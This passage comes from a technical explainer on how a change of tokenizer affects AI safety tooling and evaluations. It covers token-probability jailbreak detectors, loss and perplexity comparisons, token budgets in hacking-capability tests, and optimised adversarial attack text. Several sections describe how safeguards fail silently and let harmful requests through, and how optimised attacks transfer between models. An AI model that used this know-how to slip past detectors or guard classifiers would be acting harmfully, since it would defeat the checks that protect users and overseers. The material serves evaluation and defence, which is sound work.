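Some detectors read the probabilities a model assigns to particular tokens. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade how malicious a request is, and read the probabilities of the digits 0 to 9 instead of waiting for a written answer. In Llama 3's vocabulary, the digits are tokens 15 to 24. After rescaling the ten probabilities to add up to 1, SelfGrader computes

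score = 0 × *p*₀ + 1 × *p*₁ + … + 9 × *p*₉

It also asks how harmless the request is, reverses that score and averages the two.

If tokens 15 to 24 were punctuation marks in a new vocabulary, the calculation would still return a number between 0 and 9. If the model assigned equal probability to all ten marks, every request would score 4.5, and the system would either block every request or allow every request, depending on the threshold.

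Lists of refusal words have the same weakness. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses words such as "sorry" and "cannot" to find the part of a model's internal activity associated with refusal, and strengthens that activity when an attack has weakened it. The method looks up each word's row in the model's output matrix by token ID, so with outdated IDs it would pick the rows of unrelated words and steer the model towards those.

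Storing the words themselves is safer than storing their token IDs, but a new tokenizer may split a word that was one token into several. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identifies the tokens that matter most for a model's safety behaviour and repeats the search for each model. The top ten for Gemma 2 9B include "cannot", while those for Llama 3.1 8B include "can" and "'t".

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a careful conversion helps. Its detector, LADE, checks the probabilities a model assigns to 500 possible first tokens of its reply. It blocks a request if the pattern closely resembles those produced by known harmful requests.

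To move the list to another vocabulary, LADE turns each token back into text, tokenizes it again and keeps the first meaningful piece. Several old tokens can become the same new one. In the toy example, "safe" and "sa" would both become "s" in the second vocabulary, and a naive detector would count the probability of "s" twice. LADE gives full weight to the old token that was more probable on harmless requests and scales down the other. If their average probabilities were 0.02 and 0.005, the weights would be 1 and 0.25.

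Lee and colleagues tried every pairing of six models, with one supplying the list and the other using it. Average accuracy was 96.6% with the full conversion. Without these two steps, the average fell to 89.3%, and several transfers to Llama 2 were only about 40% accurate.

Even a correct conversion doesn't guarantee that the detector will work on a new version of the model, because the detector relies on what the model learned in safety training. Its accuracy was 94.0% on the chat version of Gemma 7B but only 68.4% on the pretrained version, although both use the same vocabulary.

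### Which failures are easy to notice

Some failures produce an error immediately. If a list of token IDs made for GPT-4o's vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens includes ID 150,000, looking it up in Llama 3's vocabulary will fail because that vocabulary has only 128,256 entries. Low IDs, such as those assigned to digits, exist in almost any vocabulary and cause no error. A filter that blocks too many ordinary requests is also fairly easy to notice, because users complain.

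Most of the failures that let harmful requests through are hard to notice because the safeguards keep returning normal-looking results. This happens when a list of control strings is outdated, a guard model can't interpret text that the main model can, or a detector checks the wrong tokens. The main model's refusal rate may not reveal these failures either, because evaluators often test the model without the surrounding system.

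Developers can detect some of these failures. Software that stores strings can look up their token IDs at startup and stop if any string is no longer a single token. Leong recommends treating an empty reply from a guard as a failure. Developers can also send each safeguard a few harmless, harmful and encoded prompts with known correct verdicts, and check the results separately from the model's own answers.

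Monitoring a classifier's scores can also help. Leong's monitor compares recent scores with a stored sample and detected 86.8% of the artificial shifts in a test. But its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on more varied harmless traffic, and recalibrating it on that traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%. A developer who changes a tokenizer may therefore have to recalibrate both the classifier and the monitor, or the monitor's alarms will be hard to interpret.

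## Can loss and likelihood scores be compared across tokenizers?

Some evaluations measure the probability a model assigns to existing text, to find out how well it predicts language or which of several answers it favours. The stereotype and hate-speech scores described earlier work this way. Because a model assigns probabilities to tokens, a new tokenizer changes the numbers used to calculate such a score, even if the model predicts the text as well as before.

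### Three ways to report the same loss

To score a text, an evaluator splits it into *N* tokens and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave each one, based on the tokens before it. The total loss is

*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_N)

with natural logarithms. A token that the model was certain of adds nothing, and an unexpected one adds a lot. The usual measures are

loss per token = *L* ÷ *N*

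perplexity = e^(*L* ÷ *N*)

bits per byte = *L* ÷ (*B* × log 2)

where *B* is the text's length in bytes. Dividing by log 2, about 0.693, converts the loss into bits. Researchers also call the loss per token "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity". Lower is better for all three measures.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The evaluator gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability of "chocolate", does the same for the other words, and averages the negative logarithms. If the tokens "really", "like" and "chocolate" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the total loss would be 4.61 and the loss per token 1.54. The perplexity would be 4.64, meaning that on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.64 equally likely tokens. The three words and their spaces take 22 bytes, which gives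 0.30 bits per byte.

### Equal predictions, unequal perplexity

Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a 500-byte text, but one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 135. That ratio, 1.35, is the top of the range Anthropic gave for Opus 4.7.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 135 |
| Total loss | 200 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.00 | 1.48 |
| Perplexity | 7.39 | 4.40 |
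| Bits per byte | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Model B has much lower perplexity, although the two models predict the text equally well. Model B's tokens are shorter, so each one is easier to predict, but the text contains more of them. Bits per byte avoids the problem because the number of bytes depends only on the text.

Evaluators can also correct a perplexity by spreading the total loss over another tokenizer's token count:

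corrected perplexity = perplexity^(own tokens ÷ reference tokens)

For Model B this gives 4.40^1.35, or 7.39, the same as Model A. Taylor and McCoy, who call this method the Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, applied it to 18 open models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia text, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. These are four of the results:

| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Corrected perplexity |
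|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 288,768 | 10.20 | 10.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 299,008 | 9.80 | 10.63 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |

Before the correction, Qwen appears to beat Llama and Mixtral appears to beat Gemma, but after it, Qwen falls slightly behind Llama and Mixtral slightly behind Gemma. Mixtral's tokenizer produces 13.8% more tokens than Llama's, but the correction raises Mixtral's perplexity by 21.6% because it uses the token ratio as an exponent.

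Bits per byte and this correction both leave out some of a text's probability. A text can be tokenized in many ways, and its probability is the sum over all of them, but the usual calculation includes only the canonical tokenization. Taylor and McCoy mention a proposal to add the others, which takes a lot of computation. The missing part is probably small for a model trained only on canonical tokenizations.

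### Untrained models don't tie

Many researchers treat bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that it isn't. They consider models that have learned nothing, which ought to tie on a neutral measure. An untrained model gives each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary about the same probability, so every token costs log₂ *V* bits:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ *V*

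Both toy tokenizers from earlier have 29 entries, so an untrained model that gives every entry equal probability has a loss of 4.86 bits per token with either one. The first tokenizer splits "safest" into three tokens and the second into four. The word has six bytes, so the untrained models score 2.43 and 3.24 bits per byte. The first model scores better only because the text used to build its vocabulary contained "safe" so often.

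Vocabulary size also affects the score. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, so a text needs fewer of them, but the loss on each one is higher. With the 256 single bytes as the vocabulary, an untrained model always scores exactly 8 bits per byte. With 24,000 entries, its loss is 14.6 bits per token, so it would score 3.6 if tokens averaged four bytes. With a million entries, its loss is 20 bits per token, and tokens would have to average about 5.5 bytes to match that score.

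Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored lowest on English web text with a vocabulary of around 24,000 entries. The minimum was at 504 entries for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, and they found no minimum for Chinese in a search up to 1.05 million. The tokenization algorithm also affects the score. At a vocabulary size of 200,000, untrained models' scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte between ordinary byte-pair encoding and SuperBPE, a variant that can merge text across the usual pre-tokenization cuts.

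One reply to the objection is that nobody deploys an untrained model. Another, which Schaeffer and Koyejo accept, is that bits per byte still gives two models the same score if they assign the same probability to every text. This second reply seems decisive for comparing finished systems. The objection matters when someone wants to know how much of a difference in scores comes from what the models learned, because a vocabulary built from English makes English text more probable before any training. Training probably removes much of this head start, since a model learns early on how common each token is, but scores for untrained models can't show how much remains.

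### Why no measure can be neutral in every way

Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no other measure can fully solve the problem. They list three properties that one would want:

- For a given tokenizer, only the true probabilities get the best expected score.
- Two systems that assign the same probability to every text get the same score, however they split it.
- Untrained models get the same score whatever their tokenizers.

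The theorem concerns tokenizers that can reproduce any text exactly and whose untrained models make different predictions. With two such systems, X and Y, the true probabilities of texts could be the ones X assigns. In principle, a model could use X's tokenizer and copy Y's predictions. In that case, X must score better than the copy, because only X's predictions are true. The copy must score the same as Y, because their predictions are identical. X therefore scores better than Y, so the two untrained models don't tie.

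A researcher therefore has to choose which property to give up. With bits per byte, untrained models with different tokenizers can score differently. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score makes those models tie, but then two systems with identical predictions can score differently. The adjusted score measures how far each model has moved from its own starting point, which is reasonable for studying training but less useful for judging which finished model predicts better.

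The choice of measure can change which vocabulary appears best. Unigram-normalized loss measures a model's probability for each token relative to how common that token is. Tao and colleagues supported its use by showing a correlation of 0.989 with a measure closely related to bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo reanalysed those runs and found that the agreement came from model size, since larger models do better on both measures. Once they removed the average effect of size, the correlation fell to 0.057. The best vocabulary differed between the two measures at every model size.

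### A lower loss need not mean better answers

Bits per byte may measure prediction well and still be a poor guide to task performance. To test this, Schaeffer and Koyejo used the 85 tokenizers in TokEval's larger collection of runs. For each benchmark, they measured bits per byte on the problems and their reference answers, then compared it with the model's score.

| Benchmark | Correlation between bits per byte and score |
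|---|---|
| BLiMP (English grammar) | +0.02 |
| MBPP (programming) | −0.22 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −0.28 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −0.30 |

If loss predicted scores well, the correlations would be near −1, because a lower loss should go with a higher score. Even the strongest correlation here accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Scores on these benchmarks vary between repeat runs, which must explain some of the weakness. But this noise can't be the whole explanation, because BLiMP is the least noisy of the four benchmarks and its scores show no correlation with loss.

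These models are also very similar to one another. Among models of very different sizes, those with lower loss generally perform better, as the runs from Tao and colleagues suggest for loss itself. Bits per byte is least informative about small differences, like those a change of tokenizer usually makes.

Loss and accuracy can also disagree for a more general reason. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can have lower perplexity without being more accurate. For example, two models might answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all of them right with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 90 questions and 0.40 on the other ten, so it gets ten wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

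### Format, decision and rendering

Schaeffer and Koyejo also explain where the bits go when a model answers a multiple-choice question. The cost of the correct answer is the sum of three parts:

- The format term is the cost of replying with one of the options at all.
- The decision term is the cost of choosing the correct option, given that the reply is one of them.
- The rendering term is the cost of writing that option in exactly the expected form.

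Suppose a model has a 20% chance of replying with one of the options, a 50% chance of then choosing the right one, and an 80% chance of writing it as "B" rather than "(B)". These steps add 2.32, 1.00 and 0.32 bits to the loss, for a total of 3.64. If another tokenizer raised the first probability to 80%, the loss would fall to 1.64 bits, less than half what it was. A test that only compares the options would still give the same accuracy, because the probability of choosing the right one hasn't changed.

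To see which part varies in practice, they scored 49 models from TokSuite and TokEval on four benchmarks, once by answer letter and once by answer text. Each option had only one accepted form, so the rendering term was zero. In all 16 comparisons, the format term accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision term. With answer text, the decision term's share ranged from 3% to 46%, though the margin of error for HellaSwag extended above 50%.

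The results for letters provide little evidence about better models. All 49 models chose letters at chance level, so the decision term could hardly vary with the tokenizer.

The rendering term matters more for safety, because a model can refuse a request in many ways. Suppose an evaluator measures the loss on one reference refusal that begins "I can't help". If a new version is more likely to write "I cannot help", the loss goes up even if the model refuses just as often. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score that is best only when a model predicts the exact wording correctly can't also ignore the wording. A refusal rate measures whether a model refuses more directly, because it counts outcomes.

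### Multiple-choice questions scored by likelihood

Evaluators often use likelihood to score multiple-choice tests, especially for models that haven't had chat training. In one of Schaeffer and Koyejo's examples, the question is which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system: safety goggles, a breathing mask, rubber gloves or a lead apron.

In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the four options under the letters A to D, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters. In answer-text scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "breathing mask". A widely used program, lm-evaluation-harness, reports two accuracies, one based on each option's total log-probability and the other on that total divided by the option's number of characters.

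Comparing answer options within a single model avoids much of the tokenizer problem, because anything that affects all options equally cancels out. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models' loss on the correct letter in MMLU varied from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte as the vocabulary grew. Accuracy stayed at 22.95% because the models always picked the first option, which was correct for that share of the questions.

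But the effect of tokenization doesn't cancel as well when the options differ in token count. Suppose the options are "safe" and "rest". The first toy tokenizer uses one token for "safe" and four for "rest", and the second does the reverse. An untrained model gives every token a probability of 1 in 29, so it picks "safe" with the first tokenizer and "rest" with the second. On real answer texts, untrained models also favoured the options with the fewest tokens, although their accuracy changed by only a few points. A well-trained model depends much less on token count, but a model that is weak in a language may still favour whichever answer its tokenizer encodes as a single token.

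Dividing by characters doesn't remove this preference, because the total probability already reflects how the text was split, but it does at least use the same divisor for every tokenizer. Dividing by tokens would add a new distortion. If two six-letter options each had a total loss of 6, and the tokenizer split one into two tokens and the other into three, the losses per token would be 3 and 2, and the script would select the second option only because it was split into more tokens.

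### The space before the answer letter

Another weakness of option-letter scoring is that it can depend on how the tokenizer handles the space before the letter. A prompt usually ends with "Answer:", and the letter follows after a space. In the format that Schaeffer and Koyejo describe, the scored string includes the space, so the software measures the probability of a space and "B" together. In many vocabularies that combination is one token, separate from the token for "B" alone.

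If the evaluator ends the prompt with the space instead and scores "B" by itself, the text is the same but the tokens are different. The model receives a lone space followed by a bare letter, a tokenization it may rarely have seen in training. The bare "B" has its own vector, learned largely from other contexts, such as the start of a line. The model might give " B" a probability of 0.5 and " C" 0.3 in the usual arrangement, but give the bare "B" 0.3 and the bare "C" 0.4, which would change its answer from B to C. If this affected some models more than others, it could also change their ranking.

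Whether the arrangement matters depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that works on single bytes always separates the space from the letter, so both versions of the prompt produce the same sequence and the same score. A developer who changes the tokenizer but keeps an old test script may therefore switch the model from a familiar split to an unfamiliar one.

A script that reads only the first token of each option to save time could fail completely. If the new tokenizer splits " B" into a space and "B", the first token is the same space for all four options. The options would then tie, and a script that breaks ties by choosing the first option would answer A every time. The resulting score would look like random guessing. Evaluators can guard against this by printing the token sequence for one complete question and checking that it matches what the tokenizer produces for the whole text at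 once.

### A proposed limit based on loss

These details have recently become relevant to policy. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) argues that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress at prediction, or equivalently compression, as the main source of new capabilities. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to the central paragraph, which is quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

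Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, each measured on a fixed set of unseen text from OpenAI's codebase before the training that turns it into an assistant. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

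On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Davidmanheim objects to the proposed limits because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their loss per token, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit. The paragraph that proposes the limits doesn't specify a tokenizer or a unit of text. Three OpenAI employees replied that the paragraph was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizer differences would be easy.

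The effect could be large. In Willison's test, Anthropic's new tokenizer used 27% more tokens than its old one for the same Python code. A model with a loss of 0.89 per token on that code under the old tokenizer would have a loss of 0.70 under the new one, with no change in its predictions. GPT-4o is at about 0.90 on OpenAI's curve, and 0.70 is the upper edge of the range in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities. A limit on loss per token would also give developers a reason to choose longer tokens, which raise the loss per token without making a model weaker.

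The arithmetic is simple, as the OpenAI employees say. A company knows how many tokens and bytes its test text contains, so it can report bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo's objection to that measure matters little here, because a limit concerns how well the finished system predicts, regardless of whether the vocabulary or the training is responsible.

Agreeing on a common text would be harder. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. One company's code may be more predictable than another's, and bits per byte wouldn't correct for that.

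### Even the shape can mislead

If two tokenizers' token counts differ by a constant ratio, the difference scales the whole curve of loss per token by a constant factor. Percentage changes remain comparable, but a fall of 0.1 doesn't mean the same on both curves. If a developer changes the tokenizer partway through, the curve also has a step at that point unless the developer corrects for it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the change of vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer vocabulary generally needs fewer tokens, so an uncorrected curve would make the later models look worse than they are. If it needed 3% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, the loss per token from GPT-4o onwards would be about 0.03 too high compared with GPT-4's. That is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and the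 much larger GPT-4.5, and a substantial part of the slow decline of only about 0.07 between 2022 and early 2026.

Such an error would understate the earlier progress and so exaggerate how sharply progress accelerated. It couldn't have caused the acceleration, because the trend broke in 2026 and OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6 appear to share one vocabulary. Mowshowitz mentions other possible measurement problems, including the small amount of text in OpenAI's test.

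The question matters more for Anthropic because its curve runs from Claude 1 to recent models and includes Mythos Preview, which seems to have the new tokenizer. If the curve showed loss per token without a correction, the 27% increase in tokens for code would by itself make loss appear to drop by about 21%. Mowshowitz suggests that comparisons within one model family matter most at first, but a tokenizer change can distort those too. Each company could remove the doubt by publishing the token and byte counts of its test text for every model on the curve.

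### What a corrected loss still misses

Kaplan's main objections would remain even if every lab used the same tokenizer. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later training in which it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives examples comparing loss with an index of capabilities. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. Tokenizers are unlikely to explain these results, because the models in each comparison probably share one.

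The other drawbacks are that developers could shift their loss figures by changing how they train the model or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* describes an extreme case of gaming in which a model can never write the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

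Ivanov also estimated how much progress a limit on loss would miss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov corrected their loss for tokenizer differences and measured it on text from after all the models' training data ended, to avoid testing them on text they had already seen. Among models with equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. The result was similar for web pages and code.

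If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts it would apply so directly, because companies that could no longer improve their models through pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

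## Which safety test results still hold for a version with a new tokenizer?

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 500 harmful prompts and it answers 17 of them unsafely, a rate of 3.4%. The developer then releases a version with a new tokenizer. Someone who says that the old test still works could mean three different things:

- Evaluators can run the same test on the new version.
- The two versions' scores are comparable, because they measure the same thing on the same scale.
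- The old version's result is also true of the new version.

The evaluator can send the new version the same 500 prompts and count the unsafe answers in the same way. If there are now 25, the new rate of 5.0% is comparable with the old rate of 3.4%. But the old result doesn't hold for the new version, and anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the rate by about a third.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was more honest than Opus 4.6 and more resistant to prompt injection, but modestly weaker in that it tended to give overly detailed advice on using controlled substances more safely. Anthropic could make these comparisons because it could reuse its tests and the scores were comparable. It couldn't have told from Opus 4.6's results alone which behaviours would improve and which would get worse.

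Whether evaluators can reuse a test and compare its scores depends on what the test relies on:

| Kind of test | Can evaluators reuse it? | Are the scores comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts, with replies judged as text | Yes | Yes, if the settings match |
| Tasks with a token limit | Yes | Only if the limit is generous or adjusted |
| Likelihood of given sentences | Yes | Often not |
| Attack text tuned to the old version | Yes | No |
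| Stored token IDs | No | No |

In none of these cases does the old version's score tell evaluators what the new version will do.

### Fixed prompts and judged replies

Refusal tests are among the easiest to carry over. The evaluator stores the prompts as text, and the judge reads the replies as text, so neither step depends on the model's vocabulary.

The other test conditions have to match as well. Each version needs its own correct chat template and, where the developer still allows them, the same sampling settings. The judge should also stay the same. If an evaluator uses the developer's latest model as the judge and upgrades it along with the model under test, a stricter judge could make the new version look less safe than the old one.

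Scores on prompts with misspellings or unusual characters are still comparable, even though the new version may process these prompts better or worse. Users type characters, so a test of how a model handles them should include the tokenizer's effects. A token limit can make scores incomparable, because the evaluator chose it and it can change a score even if the model behaves exactly as before.

### How evaluators set token limits

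Many tests of dangerous capabilities give a model a long task, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and let it work until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. If a new tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, the top of Anthropic's range for Opus 4.7, the same token limit holds about a quarter less text, and the new version has less room to complete the task.

The effect on the score depends on whether the token limit is tight. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a deliberately tight limit of 2.5 million tokens for each of AISI's narrower hacking tasks, set so that results are comparable over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a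 given reliability (here 80%). AISI acknowledges that results under this limit understate what models can do.

AISI has also shown how much such a cap matters. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimated time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. A budget 20 times as large therefore gives a horizon seven times as long. If the horizon grows smoothly as a power of the budget, the exponent is

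log 7 ÷ log 20 ≈ 0.65

and a tokenizer that produces 1.35 times as many tokens would divide the horizon by 1.35^0.65, or about 1.2. A model with a horizon of 2 hours would appear to have one of about 1 hour 40 minutes. AISI estimated in February 2026 that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so the error would hide a little over a month of progress. It is much smaller than the difference between a weak model and a strong one, but it makes the new version look less dangerous than it is.

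The cap can't explain the recent acceleration that AISI reports. One of the two models above the earlier trend is Mythos Preview, which seems to have Anthropic's new tokenizer, so any effect of the cap would have lowered its score. There was little room for such an effect, because Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks within the cap on every attempt.

METR, a nonprofit that measures the same kind of horizon on software tasks, tries to set token limits high enough that they hardly affect the results. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. When METR repeated one of the Opus measurements with 32 million, the result barely changed. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million from the start because OpenAI's interface lacked a feature that METR's software normally used, so each action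 took more tokens. The tokens beyond the first 5 million made only a modest difference.

With token limits this high, a new tokenizer should have little effect. If the same text takes 1.35 times as many tokens, a limit of 32 million holds as much text as 23.7 million tokens did before, which is still far beyond the point where scores level off. METR's staff also check after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But a check on an earlier model can't show that the limit will be high enough for the next one, because newer models often make better use of high token limits.

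### The effect differs between benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how much a tokenizer change would matter on other tests. The researchers, working mainly at AISI, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. These budgets cover everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. For five benchmarks, the table shows the typical published budget, the larger budget the researchers used, and the average gain in percentage points (for HealthBench, points on its own scale).

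| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

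AISI found that each doubling of the budget on its hacking tasks raised the success rate by about the same number of points. If the same holds for FrontierMath, the 11.7-point gain over 3.3 doublings works out to about 3.5 points per doubling. A factor of 1.35 is 0.43 of a doubling, so the new tokenizer would lower a model's FrontierMath score by about 1.5 points and barely lower its HealthBench score. These estimates are rough because the gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath test had only 12 tasks.

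An average also hides the effect on individual tasks. If a model used to solve a task after 9 million tokens, the same work would now take about 12.2 million, so the model would fail under a limit of 10 million. Around 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. These tend to be the tasks that would take a person longest, and they are probably the most important for judging danger.

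McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score as a curve over many budgets, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. Their own main comparisons between generations should be largely free of tokenizer effects, because the Claude models in them all came out before Anthropic changed its tokenizer, and OpenAI's models appear to share a vocabulary. For later Claude models, a budget of the same number of tokens would no longer cover the same amount of text.

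An evaluator who has plotted scores against the number of tokens used can easily correct for the new tokenizer. If it produces 1.35 times as many tokens for the same text, they can compare the old version's score at 10 million tokens with the new version's at 13.5 million, provided that the test ran that far. If they stopped both versions at 10 million, they would have to run the new one again.

The correction is imperfect because an evaluation can contain several token limits. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning for each reply, and their software replaced the earlier part of a conversation with a summary once it exceeded 130,000 tokens. With the new tokenizer, the conversation would reach that limit after text that used to take about 96,000 tokens. The model would therefore lose details sooner, and reading the final score at a different token total wouldn't correct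 for that. Some evaluators also tell a model how many tokens it has left. METR saw some models' scores jump near the end of the budget, when a reminder prompted them to submit their work, so cutting off a longer run at 10 million tokens isn't the same as giving the model a 10-million-token limit.

### What the correction should leave alone

A new version can use more tokens because its tokenizer splits the same text into more pieces or because the model writes more text. Both are true of Opus 4.7, which also thinks more at high effort settings. Evaluators should treat only the tokenizer's increase as an artefact and remove it, because any extra reasoning a model needs to solve a task is a property of the model.

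A new tokenizer can increase the number of tokens in a given text while other changes to the model reduce the number it uses per task. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's token use improved at every effort setting on an internal programming test, despite the new tokenizer. Comparing only the total tokens per task would hide the tokenizer's effect. An evaluator can isolate that effect by counting the tokens in transcripts from tests of the old version with both tokenizers.

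The transcripts should come from the test itself, because the ratio depends on the kind of text. They should also include what the model read. According to *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), most of an agent's tokens come from the files, tool results and earlier turns it rereads at each step, not from what it writes.

### Limits in bytes, money or time

An evaluator could avoid the conversion by setting the limit in bytes of text, which don't depend on a tokenizer. This is simple for open models, but commercial providers often hide part of a model's reasoning and report only how many tokens it took. Outsiders then have to estimate the number of bytes from the token count.

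A budget based on price is easier to measure, but it still depends on the tokenizer. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) used such a budget to test a small GPT-5.4 model that costs \$0.75 per million input tokens and \$4.50 per million output tokens, so each input token counted as about a sixth of an output token. A run with 90,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would use 25,000 units of the budget. If a new tokenizer raised both counts by 35%, the same text would use 33,750 units.

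The same is true of a limit in dollars if the price per token stays the same, as it did between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If the developer also cut the price, the same limit would cover more text even though the model hadn't changed. A dollar limit is therefore poorly suited to tracking a model's ability over time, but it suits tests of how much harm someone could do with a given sum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. This measure needs no correction when a new tokenizer makes each task more expensive, because the extra expense is a real difference.

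Saving tokens doesn't always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool results. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and rereading it.

Time limits depend on the speed of the provider's computers. METR doesn't report how long models take, because this varies too much with the provider and the setup. A limit on turns doesn't depend on the tokenizer or the hardware, but a model can do a lot more in one long turn than in one short one. To compare budgets, McFadyen and colleagues had to convert two limits from published tests into tokens: 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.3 hours on TerminalBench. They checked how many tokens their own runs had used by each limit, so the converted limits depend on the tokenizers of the models they ran.

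No unit suits every purpose. For comparing two versions' abilities, the most practical choice is probably a token limit scaled by the measured ratio between the two tokenizers' token counts, or a limit high enough that scores have levelled off. Evaluators should publish the unit, and what counts towards it, with the result.

### Attack text tuned to the old version

Some safety tests include text that a program has optimised against a particular model. The program tries many small changes to a sequence of tokens and keeps those that bring the model closer to an unsafe answer. The resulting text often looks like nonsense, and it may work only because of how the model responds to that exact sequence. A new tokenizer splits the same characters differently, so the new version receives a different sequence.

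A low success rate on the new version is then weak evidence that it is robust. Suppose the stored attacks succeed on 40% of requests with the old version and 3% with the new one. The comparison is unfair because the program searched for weaknesses only in the old version. A new search against the new version might also succeed 40% of the time. Wolf and colleagues avoided this problem by running a separate search for each model.

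If an attack saved from tests of an earlier version succeeds against the new one, the new version has that weakness. Old attacks can therefore be worth rerunning, as long as evaluators don't treat failed attacks as evidence of safety.

Attacks sometimes work across tokenizers. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) optimised text on Llama and Qwen models to make them reason for longer about school mathematics. Both sets of text lengthened the answers of the OpenAI models it tested, which use a different tokenizer. On DeepSeek-R1, the text made for Qwen added 260 tokens, but the text made for Llama had no such effect. The paper describes how well the tokenizers match as critical. But Llama and Qwen also differ in their training, so this comparison can't show that the tokenizer caused the difference.

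Guard classifiers show the same pattern, since some inputs that fooled Leong's DeBERTa classifier also got past Llama Guard. A new tokenizer may stop some old attacks, but developers can't count on it to stop them all.

Attacks people write in ordinary language, such as a request inside a fictional story, depend much less on exact tokens. Evaluators can reuse them much like other fixed prompts, although the developer may have trained the new version on published examples of these attacks.

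### Is the difference between two versions real?

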